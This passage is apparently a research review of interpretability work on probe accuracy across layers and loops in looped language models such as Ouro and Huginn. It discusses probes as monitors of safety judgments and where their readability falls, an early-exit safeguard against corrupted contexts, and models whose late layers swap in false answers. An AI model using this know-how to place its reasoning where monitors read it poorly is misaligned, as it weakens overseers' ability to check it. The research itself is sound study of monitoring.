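Misleading examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without special training. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks preceded by up to 40 worked examples. In some prompts, they consistently labeled each class with the name of another. They used the logit lens to decode a prediction from each layer.

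In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples had correct or swapped labels. After a certain layer, it kept improving with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. The full model was 37.4% accurate after swapped examples, and removing the contribution of every layer after the 16th raised this to 47.7%. With correct examples, the same change lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

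Removing only the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy after swapped examples to 47.6%, while removing only the late feed-forward steps left it at 38.0%. The late heads were therefore mainly responsible for the lost accuracy, and some of them copied the false labels from earlier in the prompt. The benefit was much smaller in the other two models for which Halawi and colleagues report this comparison, at 2.7 percentage points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX. Each accuracy had a standard error of about 1.5 points.

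Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found the same late drop in newer models, including Llama 3 8B, and used it to build a safeguard. Their system answers from the first layer whose confidence passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it ignores the supplied examples or documents and answers from the question alone. They set the threshold on separate data to limit how far harmful context can reduce accuracy below the model's accuracy without context.

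These falls differ from a fall in probe accuracy, because the logit lens measures what the model would answer, whereas a probe measures what a trained classifier can recover. Late layers can bring in false information from the prompt and change the answer while a probe can still recover the correct one, as happened in the quirky models. Specialising in output can therefore mean at least two things: encoding the same information in a form suited to the next token, or replacing one planned answer with another. The evidence supports both in particular cases, but neither explains every late fall, and for many labels probe accuracy does not fall at all.

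### Choosing a layer

The last and middle layers are both poor defaults for a probe. The best layer depends partly on what the probe is for. A probe for detecting refusals could reasonably use the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B. A probe that must keep working when the model gives false answers needs a layer where it is less likely to learn to predict the model's output instead of whether a statement is true.

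For that purpose, Mallen and colleagues propose taking the earliest layer ℓ that satisfies

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5),

with both values measured on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule takes the earliest one that reaches 0.88. With layers chosen this way, the best probing method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. The rule can go wrong when the text itself gives the label away. In Fatima's looped model, where even the input embedding had an AUROC of 1.0, it would select a layer that had computed nothing.

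Some comparisons between models probe each one at the same relative depth, such as 80% of the way through its layers. This avoids searching for the best layer, but it doesn't put the models at the same stage of processing. In Marín's data, 80% depth is 59 percentage points past the peak in StableLM-2 but 28 past it in Gemma 2. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 3B have the same peak accuracy, 0.78. If accuracy fell in a straight line from the peak to the last layer, they would score about 0.72 and 0.74 at 80% depth, which could be mistaken for a small difference in knowledge.

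Comparing models at a fixed depth can also distort the apparent effect of size. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model scores 0.11 higher than the 1-billion one when each is probed at its best layer, and 0.14 higher at the last layer. Within one model, probing at 80% of depth can favour one label over another. In Qwen3-1.7B, that depth is about layer 22, which is after the best layers for recent events and correctness but before the best layer for refusal.

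Comparisons are fairer when researchers choose the layer separately for each model and label, using nested cross-validation. Publishing the probe's accuracy and uncertainty at every layer also lets readers see whether a difference between two models holds across depths or appears only at the chosen layer.

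## Probe accuracy across the loops of looped models

Some of the drops in probe accuracy in the late layers of ordinary transformers may come from those layers' particular weights. Looped models reuse the same weights in every loop, so differences in weights can't explain a drop from one loop to the next. Chen and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell as they added loops to four Ouro models, but Kirin found that it rose in three of the same models.

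### Falling probe accuracy and improving verdicts

Chen and colleagues tested whether looping helps a model put into words what a probe can find in its hidden states. They thought extra loops might work as a form of introspection because each loop takes the model's own state as input. They ran the base and reasoning-tuned versions of the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro models with every number of loops from one to eight.

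The models and probes judged the safety of question-and-answer pairs and the correctness of answers to mathematics problems. The safety pairs came from the BeaverTails dataset, with 8,000 safe and 8,000 unsafe pairs for training and 1,000 of each for testing. For mathematics, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote ten answers to each of many problems from the DeepMath dataset. The researchers kept only problems that Qwen3-235B solved 40% to 60% of the time, then drew 8,000 correct and 8,000 incorrect answers for training and 2,000 of each for testing. Because of this selection, a probe could learn little about an answer's correctness from the problem's difficulty.

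They trained linear probes on hidden states from the layer at 80% depth. For self-verification, they asked the model in words for its judgment, without extra training. They scored both methods by accuracy and by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are positive with the share of positive items that are flagged. The gap was the probe's score minus the self-verification score.

Self-verification generally improved with more loops, in both safety and mathematics, while the probes slowly got worse. Both changes narrowed the gap between them. Chen and colleagues show these trends in graphs but do not state their size in the text. As an invented example, if a probe fell from 90% to 86% accuracy while self-verification rose from 70% to 78%, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8, and the probe's decline would account for a third of that change. Chen and colleagues call such narrowing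 "aligning downward" and doubt that it is a desirable kind of improvement.

The paper defines self-verification as a model judging an answer it has just produced, but the answers in the experiment came from BeaverTails and Qwen3-235B. The results therefore measure what a probe can read from Ouro's states about text that Ouro did not write, which may differ from what it can read about Ouro's own answers. Because the texts were the same at every number of loops, a changing mix of errors cannot have caused the decline.

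Ouro was trained with four loops, but half of the tested settings use five to eight, a range in which its performance on other tasks also tends to fall. Chen and colleagues call the work preliminary and limit their conclusions to "a single specific implementation" of looped transformers. They do not regard the decline as an inherent flaw of looping.

Chen and colleagues also do not report two of the usual controls, probes trained on shuffled labels and a classifier that uses only the text. Nor do they specify whether answers to the same mathematics problem could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, a probe might be detecting a problem and final answer from the training set, and its accuracy could fall only because these became harder to detect in later loops.

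Sampling error also matters when accuracy declines slowly. An accuracy near 80% on 2,000 test items has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.8 percentage points. Comparing the same items at two loop counts is usually more precise, but a one-point change in a single curve would still be weak evidence.

### States do not depend on later loops

Chen and colleagues ran the model with different total numbers of loops, whereas Kirin ran it with four and read the states at each loop along the way. These procedures could give different results if the state at loop 3, say, depended on whether more loops followed. The definition of Ouro by Zhu and colleagues rules this out for a fixed text. With h(t) for the states of all tokens after loop t, and F for the full stack of layers,

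h(t) = F(h(t−1)), where h(0) is the token embeddings.

The total number of loops does not appear in this equation, so running more loops does not change the earlier states. For example, the states after loop 3 are the same whether the model runs three loops or eight on the same text.

The probes of Chen and colleagues must have read different states as the number of loops grew, since a probe on a fixed layer of a fixed loop would have scored the same every time. Adding loops leaves the earlier states unchanged, so it cannot reduce the best probe accuracy available across all loops. If a safety label is easiest to read at loop 2, a monitor can read it there while the model continues to loop 8. The decline in accuracy affects only monitors that have to use the later states.

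A model's state at loop 1 can depend on later loops if the model shares stored results between loops to save memory while generating text. Attention retrieves vectors called keys and values, which Ouro normally stores separately for each loop. Zhu and colleagues found that, during generation, Ouro could keep only the last loop's keys and values with almost no effect on GSM8K accuracy (78.85%, against 78.92% with all four sets). Loop 1 on a new token then uses results from loop 4 on earlier tokens. The number of loops can also change which words the model writes. Neither effect applies when the model processes a finished text with separate storage for each loop.

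The phrase "80% depth" is more ambiguous. It could mean 80% of the way through the repeated block, which is about layer 19 in the 24-layer model and layer 38 in the 48-layer one. This meaning is more likely, because Chen and colleagues chose the layer and the loop separately in another experiment, which injected concepts into hidden states. It could also mean 80% of the way through the whole computation. In the 24-layer model, that would be layer 19 with one loop, layer 14 of loop 2 with two loops, layer 10 of loop 3 with three, and layer 5 of loop 4 with four. Each added loop would then move the probe earlier in the block.

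Probes by Zhu and colleagues show that such a shift could matter. They gave Ouro-1.4B pairs of questions from Quora and asked whether the two questions meant the same thing. Linear probes then tried to predict the answer the model would give at the end of loop 2, 3 or 4. The probes' AUROC rose quickly within each loop and partly reset at the start of the next. If Chen and colleagues had counted depth through the whole computation, a similar reset could have made their probes look worse as the number of loops rose from one to four. Accuracy should then have recovered at five loops, where the 80% point falls at the end of loop 4.

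The label in those Quora probes was the model's own binary answer, which often changed between loops. Out of 1,000 pairs, the answers after loops 2 and 3 agreed on 551, and those after loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 361. A probe that detected the loop-2 answer perfectly would therefore have been wrong about the final answer on 639 pairs.

### Ranking probes that improve with loops

Kirin tested whether a probe could pick the best of several finished answers to the same question. The questions covered alignment, reasoning, mathematics, coding and logic. The answers came from public datasets, and many of the wrong ones in mathematics and coding were made by deliberately corrupting correct ones. The answers were in groups of about four, with 1,250 groups for training, 300 for choosing the settings and 600 for testing.

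Kirin averaged the hidden states over all tokens and trained a new ranking probe at layers 8, 16 and 24 on each of the four loops. The score is the share of test groups in which the probe ranked a best answer first, and guessing would score 0.28. The table gives the earliest layer Kirin probed in each model and, for comparison, a later layer at loop 4.

| Model | Early layer | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Later layer at loop 4 |
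|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B with further reinforcement learning | 8 of 48 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 (layer 36) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 8 of 48 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 (layer 36) |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 8 of 48 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 (layer 36) |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 of 24 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 (layer 18) |

In the three larger models, most of the improvement in probe accuracy came with the second loop. By the third, probes at layer 8 did about as well as probes at layer 36 at the end of the computation. The small changes between loops 3 and 4 are within the uncertainty of about ±0.04 per score. Ranking the answers by length did slightly worse than guessing, so length alone does not explain the probes' success.

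The improvement looks smaller when measured against Kirin's shuffled-label controls. At layer 8 of the first model in the table, the control scored 0.35 on loop 1 and 0.42 on loop 4. The real probe's advantage over the control rose by 0.13, from 0.06 to 0.19, while its raw score rose by 0.21. Kirin trained only one shuffled probe for each of four combinations of layer and loop, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

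The memory-sharing tests by Zhu and colleagues fit the weak probe result at loop 1. When Ouro-1.4B kept only the first loop's keys and values while generating text, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 18.7%. The first loop's keys and values were evidently a poor substitute for those of the later loops, although this test does not directly measure how well a probe can rank answers.

Readability also rose in Huginn, but less. Kirin read the last layer of Huginn's repeated core over its first eight loops. The score started at 0.33, dipped to 0.30 at loop 3 and reached 0.44 at loop 8, a gain of 0.107 with an interval from 0.058 to 0.157. Since Huginn ran 32 loops on average in training, these eight loops cover only the beginning of its usual computation.

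On a larger test set with 3,525 groups, probes scored 0.544 on MiniCPM-2B, Kirin's non-looped comparison model, and 0.627 on the looped Ouro model. The models differ in training data and in many other ways, so Ouro's higher score does not show that looping made the information more readable.

### Moving a probe between loops

Kirin also tested each probe on other loops without retraining it, to see whether the label's direction stays the same. The table gives the difference between that probe's score and the score of a probe trained on the loop being tested.

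| Probe's move | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 to loop 4 | −0.211 | −0.131 | −0.108 |
| Loop 2 to loop 4 | +0.007 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Loop 3 to loop 4 | +0.008 | +0.003 | +0.018 |
| Loop 4 to loop 1 | −0.045 | −0.021 | +0.009 |

Probes trained on loops 2 and 3 worked as well on loop 4 as probes trained on loop 4 itself, but probes trained on loop 1 did much worse. An earlier version of Kirin's paper concluded that the first loop stored the information in a different form. That conclusion changed because probes trained on loop 4 did about as well on loop 1 as loop 1's own probes at layers 16 and 24, and only a little worse at layer 8. A probe pointing in an unrelated direction would have scored 0.12 to 0.15 lower.

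Kirin's preferred explanation is that the direction is largely the same on all four loops but the signal along it is weak on loop 1. A probe trained on loop 1 estimates the direction poorly because the signal is faint relative to other variation. Its weights are still poor when it is applied to loop 4, even though the signal there is strong. A probe trained on loop 4 has better weights, so it can detect the weak signal on loop 1.

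The scores at layers 16 and 24 support this account. The probes Kirin trained on loop 1 scored 0.43 and 0.42 on that loop, and about 0.49 and 0.50 on loop 4, calculated by subtracting the losses in the table from the loop-4 scores. One would expect this improvement if the same signal had become stronger. At layer 8, the loop-1 probe scored about 0.40 on both loops, which fits Kirin's suggestion that the first loop may store part of the information differently there.

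Other explanations are possible. The scale or covariance of the states may change between loops. Kirin also fitted the probes for only 60 steps, which may have suited some loops better than others. Kirin moved probes from later loops to earlier ones in only one Ouro model. Moving them forward gave the same pattern in the other three, where a probe from loop 1 lost 0.18 to 0.25 on loop 4 at the earliest layer.

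### Stored facts that become readable gradually

The correctness of a long answer is a complicated label that a model may need several loops to work out. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on invented biographies and measured when simpler facts, such as a person's birth city, became readable.

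They measured readability in bits. If an attribute has K equally likely values, its entropy is H0 = log₂ K, which is 7.64 bits for 200 cities. Let CE(t) be the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a readout at loop t gives to the correct value. The number of **readable bits** is

M(t) = H0 − CE(t).

A readout that always gave the correct city a probability of 1/2 would have a CE of 1 bit and an M of 6.64. One that gave every city equal probability would have an M of zero. A confidently wrong readout that gave the correct city a probability of 1/1,000 would have an M of −2.32. M resembles the usable information of Xu and colleagues because it depends on the readout as well as the hidden state.

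Massoli and colleagues used a tuned lens as their main readout and trained it at each loop to predict the correct value instead of the model's final output. They trained the lens on 60% of the people and tested it on another 35%, whose biographies the model had seen but the lens had not. For the remaining 5%, whom neither the model nor the lens had seen, M stayed below zero at every loop, so the lens could not supply facts that the model had never stored.

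Each model ran a block of 11 layers four or eight times. In the main experiment, the models were trained only on the prediction error after the last loop. The table shows the average M over five attributes at loop 1 and the number of loops needed to reach 95% of the final value.

| People in the data | M at loop 1, four-loop model | Loops to 95% | M at loop 1, eight-loop model | Loops to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
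| 20,000 | 5.67 | 1.99 | 2.32 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 1.21 | 2.98 | −0.09 | 5.53 |
| 100,000 | −0.11 | 3.77 | −0.56 | 6.73 |

Every model finished at 8.93 bits, so the larger datasets delayed when the facts became readable but did not make them less readable in the end. The four-loop models reached 95% after about 0.50, 0.74 and 0.94 of their loops, and the eight-loop models after 0.48, 0.69 and 0.84 of theirs. (The paper prints these fractions with percent signs.) Anyone who compared the models only at loop 1 could wrongly conclude that those trained on more people had not learned the facts.

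Doubling the number of loops in training from four to eight nearly doubled the number needed to reach 95%. This is consistent with the equation for Ouro, which describes one finished model run for different numbers of loops, because the four- and eight-loop models were trained separately and had different weights.

The delay disappeared when Massoli and colleagues trained models on the prediction error at every loop. In all eight configurations, the model's own readout reached 8.89 or 8.90 bits after the first loop, within 0.02 bits of its final value. These models also had a separate normalisation step for each loop's readout, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training signal. Each combination of configuration and method had only one training run.

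Ouro was also trained on the prediction error at every loop, although with the same output weights each time. Yet Kirin's probes were weak at Ouro's first loop, and Ouro's MMLU scores were much lower after one loop than after four. The difference may lie in the task. A single pass through the block is enough to look up an invented birth city, so training at every loop can make that fact available at an earlier loop, but it can't do the same for a judgment that takes several passes to compute.

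### Intermediate results that appear in order

*Inside the Loop* shows a multi-step computation most clearly, because every intermediate result in its task has a known correct value. The prompt lists, in random order, the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes. The model has to start at one node, follow the links for a given number of hops, and write the node it reaches. Training never shows it the nodes along the way.

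The main model ran its four layers eight times. A separate probe for each hop read the model's state at the token just before the answer. On eight-hop questions, the nodes became readable in order, at roughly one per loop. The first hop took about two loops, and the model later caught up by completing two hops in one loop. On four-hop questions, probe accuracy for an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance, so the order came from what the model had learned.

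Two of the three probed models with 16 loops advanced about one hop per loop and finished by loop 12, while the models with four loops completed several hops in a single loop. The third 16-loop model reached the answer by loop 10, although the nodes for hops 2 to 7 never met the researchers' threshold for readability. It may have represented those nodes in a form that linear probes could not detect, or found the answer another way.

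After the model had passed a node, the node's selectivity stayed at or above half its peak for about two more loops, then fell below that level. Within one model, selectivity for the third node would therefore rise and then fall, while selectivity for the final node would only rise.

This fading does not happen in every looped model. Massoli and colleagues probed two models that answer questions by chaining facts stored in their weights, for example finding a person's employer and then that employer's city. Earlier results stayed linearly readable after later ones appeared in the model always trained with six loops, but became less readable in the model trained with a varying number. The two models also trained on chains of different lengths, so the varying number of loops may not explain the difference.

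Ordinary transformers can show a very different pattern on the same node-following task. In *Inside the Loop*, a 32-layer model without repeated weights learned the task at a lower learning rate. On four-hop questions, none of the nodes beyond the start were readable in its first 25 layers, and all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. When the researchers added a training signal at layers 8, 16 and 24, the nodes became readable earlier and more gradually. As with the invented biographies, the timing depended on the training method as well as the task.

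### What could explain the opposite trends

The main designs differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Task | Label | Layer | Loops | Probe | Change with more loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Judge answers on safety and mathematics | Safe or unsafe, correct or incorrect | 80% depth | 1–8 | Linear, one answer at a time | Slow fall |
| Kirin, Ouro | Rank answers in five subjects | Best answer in the group | 8, 16 and 24 of 48 | 1–4 | Linear, compares answers to one question | Rise, mostly at loop 2 |
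| Kirin, Huginn | Same | Same | Last of 4 in the core | 1–8 | Same | Smaller rise |
| Zhu and colleagues | Compare two questions | Model's own answer at that loop | All 24 | 1–4 | Linear | Rise within a loop, partial reset at the next |
| Massoli and colleagues | Recall a stored fact | Correct value | End of each loop | 1–4 or 1–8 | Tuned lens | Gradual rise, or readable at once if every loop is supervised |
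| *Inside the Loop* | Follow links between nodes | Node after each hop | All 4 | 1–8 | Linear, minus shuffled control | Each node rises in turn, and passed nodes fade |

The results of Chen and colleagues conflict with Kirin's, but the choice of model does not explain the conflict, since both studies probed three of the same models. Who wrote the answers does not explain it either, because both studies used finished answers that the probed model had not written. The equation for Ouro also rules out any effect of running more loops after the one the probe reads.

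**The range of loops tested** could explain much of the conflict. Kirin found little change between loops 3 and 4 and did not test any beyond the trained depth. The two results would be compatible if most of the decline that Chen and colleagues saw came between loops 5 and 8. But Chen and colleagues describe a slow decline across the whole range, which would include a fall between loops 1 and 2, where Kirin found the largest gain.

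**The layer** probed may also explain the difference in results. In the 48-layer model, Chen and colleagues probably probed layer 38, whereas Kirin followed layers 8, 16 and 24 across the loops and tested layer 36 only on loop 4. A probe could read a label poorly at layer 24 of loop 1 but well at layer 38, which would leave less room for improvement in later loops. But layer 36 scored 0.64 on loop 4 of Kirin's task, so for accuracy there to have fallen, it must have been higher than that on loop 1. Accuracy was only 0.42 at layer 24 of loop 1 and 0.56 at layer 8 of loop 2, so it would have had to rise steeply between them and then drop. A fall is more plausible in Ouro-1.4B, where layer 18 scored only 0.56 on loop 4, because the loop 1 score would not have had to be as high.

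Decoding results can vary sharply between layers within a loop of Huginn. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model 100 short arithmetic questions and decoded its states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes the state through Huginn's two output layers. With the logit lens, the first three layers of the core often gave numbers and the fourth almost never did. With the coda lens, nearly all of the top tokens from the fourth layer were numbers, while the first two layers gave almost none. The same state could therefore look informative or meaningless depending on the decoder. Unlike these fixed decoders, a trained probe can adapt to each layer, so its accuracy need not vary as sharply.

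**Clues about the question** may also have helped probes that classify single answers but not probes that rank two answers to the same question. Anything the two answers share, such as the topic, cancels out of a ranking probe's score. A classifying probe can use the topic if, for example, answers to questions about weapons in the safety data are unsafe more often than answers about cooking. If topics became harder to read in later loops, that probe's accuracy could fall even if the information about each answer had not weakened. This is less likely in mathematics, where the problems were selected to be moderately difficult, but neither study measured how readable the topic or wording was at each loop.

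**The amount of training data** also differed. Chen and colleagues had 16,000 labelled answers for each task, against about 5,000 for Kirin's five subjects combined. A larger training set helps most when the signal is weak, so their probes may have found information at loop 1 that Kirin's missed. The results from Kirin's moved probes are evidence against a strong signal at loop 1 along the direction that works on loop 4, but they don't rule out one along a direction that exists only in loop 1.

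The label may also affect how probe accuracy changes across loops. Zhu and colleagues examined Ouro-1.4B's final-layer states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that all began with "How to". When they plotted the directions in which the states varied most, the two groups moved further apart as the number of loops increased. Accuracy on BeaverTails fell, but BeaverTails labels a question and its answer together, while the plotted requests had no answers attached. The plot can also miss a direction in which the states vary less but which a linear probe would use. A probe might therefore have separated the groups easily even at loop 1, where they overlapped in the plot.

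No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time. A direct test would use the same answers throughout and fit both single-answer and ranking probes at several layers, including 8 and 38, on every loop from one to eight. It would also need a separate topic probe and a shuffled-label control at each layer and loop. If accuracy fell for the single-answer and topic probes but held steady for the ranking probe, the likely explanation would be that clues about the question fade. If accuracy fell for both the single-answer and ranking probes at layer 38 within the first four loops, the loss of readability would be real at that layer, and Kirin's rising scores would apply only to earlier layers.

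## Why answers fade after a looped model has computed them

Chen and colleagues found that probes on Ouro slowly became less accurate as the number of loops increased. Experiments on other tasks suggest four reasons why later loops might make a judgment harder to read after the model has computed it. Training may reward a model for reaching an answer but not for keeping it. The model may run for more loops than it did in training. Each loop may convert its results into another form before the next loop starts. Finally, intermediate results may fade once the model has used them.

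Many of these experiments decode answers with the model's own output weights, so a newly fitted probe might still find an answer that has faded.

### Training that does not reward keeping an answer

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained small looped transformers to execute state machines. A state machine has a few states and a table of rules such as "in state A, input 0 leads to state B and outputs 1". The prompt gives the starting state, the table and a sequence of inputs. After each input, the model must predict the new state and the output:

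q(k) = δ(q(k−1), a(k)) and y(k) = λ(q(k−1), a(k)).

Here a(k) is the k-th input, q(k) is the state after that input and y(k) is the output. The functions δ and λ look up the new state and the output in the table. Each state depends on the one before, and the models learned to compute one step per loop, so the answer for the eighth input first became correct at loop 8.

Training used sequences of 1 to 32 inputs and ran one loop per input. All three objectives measured error only on predictions made after the last loop. One scored only the last position, another scored every position, and the third scored one position chosen at random for each example.

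When training scores only the last position, it doesn't reward the model for keeping an answer after computing it. A sequence of eight inputs trains the model to have the eighth answer at loop 8. In a longer sequence, the model does the same computation for those eight inputs, because later inputs cannot affect earlier positions, but training doesn't score the eighth answer. Under the other two objectives, training on a sequence of 32 inputs can score the eighth answer at loop 32, 24 loops after the model computed it.

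The table shows results on sequences of 32 inputs, averaged over three models per row. An answer counts as correct only if both the state and the output are right, so random guessing would score about 9%.

| Training | Last answer correct, loop 32 | Loop 40 | Loop 64 | Loop 96 | All 32 answers correct, loop 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 100% | 28.4% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Every position | 100% | 100% | 94.3% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
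| One random position | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Last position, random number of loops | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 86.3% | 29.6% |
| Same, with truncated gradients | 69.3% | 70.3% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 0% |

The accuracy of the models trained on the last position dropped from 100% to 61% after one extra loop. Even at loop 32, these models never had all 32 answers right at once, because the early ones had already faded. Training on one random position uses the same number of labels per example, so its improvement over training on the last position must come from which positions are scored. None of the first three objectives scored the 32nd answer after loop 32, so the models that kept it until loop 64 must have generalised from keeping earlier answers.

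One of the three models trained on every position fell to 46% by loop 96, while the other two stayed at 100%. In an earlier comparison with six models per objective, models trained on the last position averaged 30.5% at loop 64, and those trained on every position averaged 97.9%.

Varying the number of training loops also helped, even when training scored only the last answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a fixed group of models that always ran four more loops than there were inputs, and a random group that ran zero to eight more, an average of four. At loop 64, the fixed group scored 30.0% and the random group 85.6%, with the random group ahead in all six pairs. But at loop 36, the depth at which the fixed group had trained, the fixed group scored 94.0% and the random group 87.3%.

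The last two rows of the table test progressive training, which Arpit Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2022 to stop recurrent networks from losing correct answers. It combines random stopping points with truncated gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and computes them by working backwards through the loops. Truncation stops this process before the earliest loops. Both rows use the same examples and stopping points, and differ only in whether some gradients are truncated.

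Truncating the gradient mostly prevented learning here, possibly because an error at loop 36 can result from a wrong step at loop 5, which a truncated gradient cannot reach. Two of the three models did not exceed 60% at any loop, so their low scores at loop 64 are not evidence of forgetting. The third reached 100% at loop 40, then fell to 77% at loop 64 and 27% at loop 96.

These models are tiny, their task is artificial, and they receive the prompt again on every loop, which Ouro does not. Training on random positions also requires a correct label for every intermediate step, and ordinary text rarely includes such labels. Better retention does not guarantee better performance on longer problems. On sequences of 64 inputs, read at loop 64, the models trained on the last position averaged 97.8%, and those trained on random positions averaged 85.9%.

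### Running past the trained depth

Ouro finished its training with four loops, so that training does little to determine what a fifth or sixth loop should do. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a public data release, gives Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on two sets of math problems at up to 20 loops.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20% | 63% | 79% | 74% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 11% | 2% |
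| MATH-500 | 24% | 61% | 73% | 72% | 67% | 53% | 29% | – | – |

Scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 both peak at the trained depth. By loop 8, the deepest setting that Chen and colleagues tested, they fall by about 8 and 6 points respectively. The decline is much worse by loop 20, when the model's outputs degenerate into endless repetition.

Even these figures may exaggerate the damage to the hidden states of a finished text, because when a model writes a solution one token at a time, one bad token can spoil everything after it. On MMLU, where the model only has to choose between options, the same model lost just 3 points between loops 4 and 8.

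Olszowiec and colleagues avoided this problem by having eight looped models predict each next token in existing prompts. The two base Ouro models predicted best at loop 3 or 4. Two extra loops lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%.

On most datasets, the two versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning predicted the words of a prompt most accurately at loop 1 or 2. In the smaller version, later loops corrected 7.0% of the predictions but turned 9.1% from right to wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall within the trained depth, although predicting a prompt's words is a different task from solving the problem it contains.

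Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62% over 16 loops. Nearly all of the gain came in the first ten, and accuracy did not fall afterwards, but the test stopped at half of Huginn's average training depth. Two other models that re-read the prompt, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, gained 2 to 4 points in the first few loops, then stayed level.

A model's overall accuracy can fall only slightly even as it loses many of its correct answers. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran TRM, a looped model with 7 million parameters, on difficult Sudoku puzzles. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates of its state and had fallen only to 58.1% after 72. Yet of the puzzles TRM had solved, it had lost the solutions to 19.7% 36 updates later. New solutions made up for many of these losses. Average probe accuracy, such as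 Chen and colleagues measured, could also hide how many answers fade, because others become readable.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the way TRM replaces its whole state at each update. Their alternative moves the state only part of the way towards the new one:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t)·(z(t) − h(t−1)).

Here z(t) is the newly computed state, and the model computes a step size γ(t) between 0 and 1. With this change, every puzzle the model solved in the comparison was still solved 36 updates later. The researchers were promoting their own design, but the result supports their explanation that later updates overwrite finished solutions.

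A looped model's preference for the correct answer can weaken well before the model gets the answer wrong. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to answer questions by chaining stored facts. They measured how far the correct answer's output score exceeded that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This lead grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank steadily. It was smaller for longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough for a wrong answer to overtake the correct one. The lead shrank more slowly in models trained with a varying number of loops, in line with the results from state machines. Feeding the prompt in again at every loop did not prevent the decline.

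### Fixed points

Some looped models can run for many extra loops because their hidden states almost stop changing. A state z* is a **fixed point** if another loop leaves it as it was:

F(z*; x) = z*,

where F is one loop and x is the prompt. At a fixed point, each layer inside the block also produces the same state on every loop, although different layers can have different states. A probe at any of these layers would therefore have the same accuracy from then on.

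Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, explain part of what makes a loop settle with a simplified model. With a single number as the state, it is

h(t+1) = ρ·h(t) + e,

where e is the contribution of the prompt. If ρ = 0.5, e = 1 and the state starts at 0, the next states are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the sequence approaches 2. If ρ = 1, the state grows by 1 on every loop and never settles. If the prompt enters only as the starting state, e is zero, and any ρ below 1 shrinks the state towards zero until no trace of the prompt is left. Real models are nonlinear and can avoid this, but the example shows why re-reading the prompt makes it easier to settle on a state that still depends on it.

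The measurements fit this account. Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops on GSM8K problems. The three that re-read the prompt, including Huginn, quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. They also trained small models with different values of ρ for at most 16 loops. The models with ρ = 0.25 predicted text about as well when run far past 16 loops, but with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

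Ouro-2.6B may be more stable than Ouro-1.4B. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token as settled if its hidden state's last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first steps. Over six loops, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in the base 2.6B model, but only 10% to 19% did in the base 1.4B model. This criterion is much weaker than reaching a fixed point, since a settled state can keep drifting in small steps.

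Training also affects whether states settle, and truncating gradients can help. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained language models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by more than 25% in models trained with full gradients, but by at most 2% when gradients passed through only the last two loops.

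This can be consistent with the state-machine result because the tasks differ. Truncated training teaches the last two loops to make a good prediction from whatever state they receive, which may favour an update that can be repeated without harming the prediction. That could be enough for ordinary text when the earlier loops also learn useful updates through the shared weights. The state-machine task requires up to 32 exact steps in order, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong.

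A looped model can settle on a wrong answer. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, gave Huginn 128 multiple-choice science questions and compared its answers at loops 24 and 32. Huginn gave the same answer at both loops on 117 questions, but 93 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy at loop 32 was 21%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Huginn did better in a separate test that scored the text of each option instead of its letter, so the format may have caused many of the errors.

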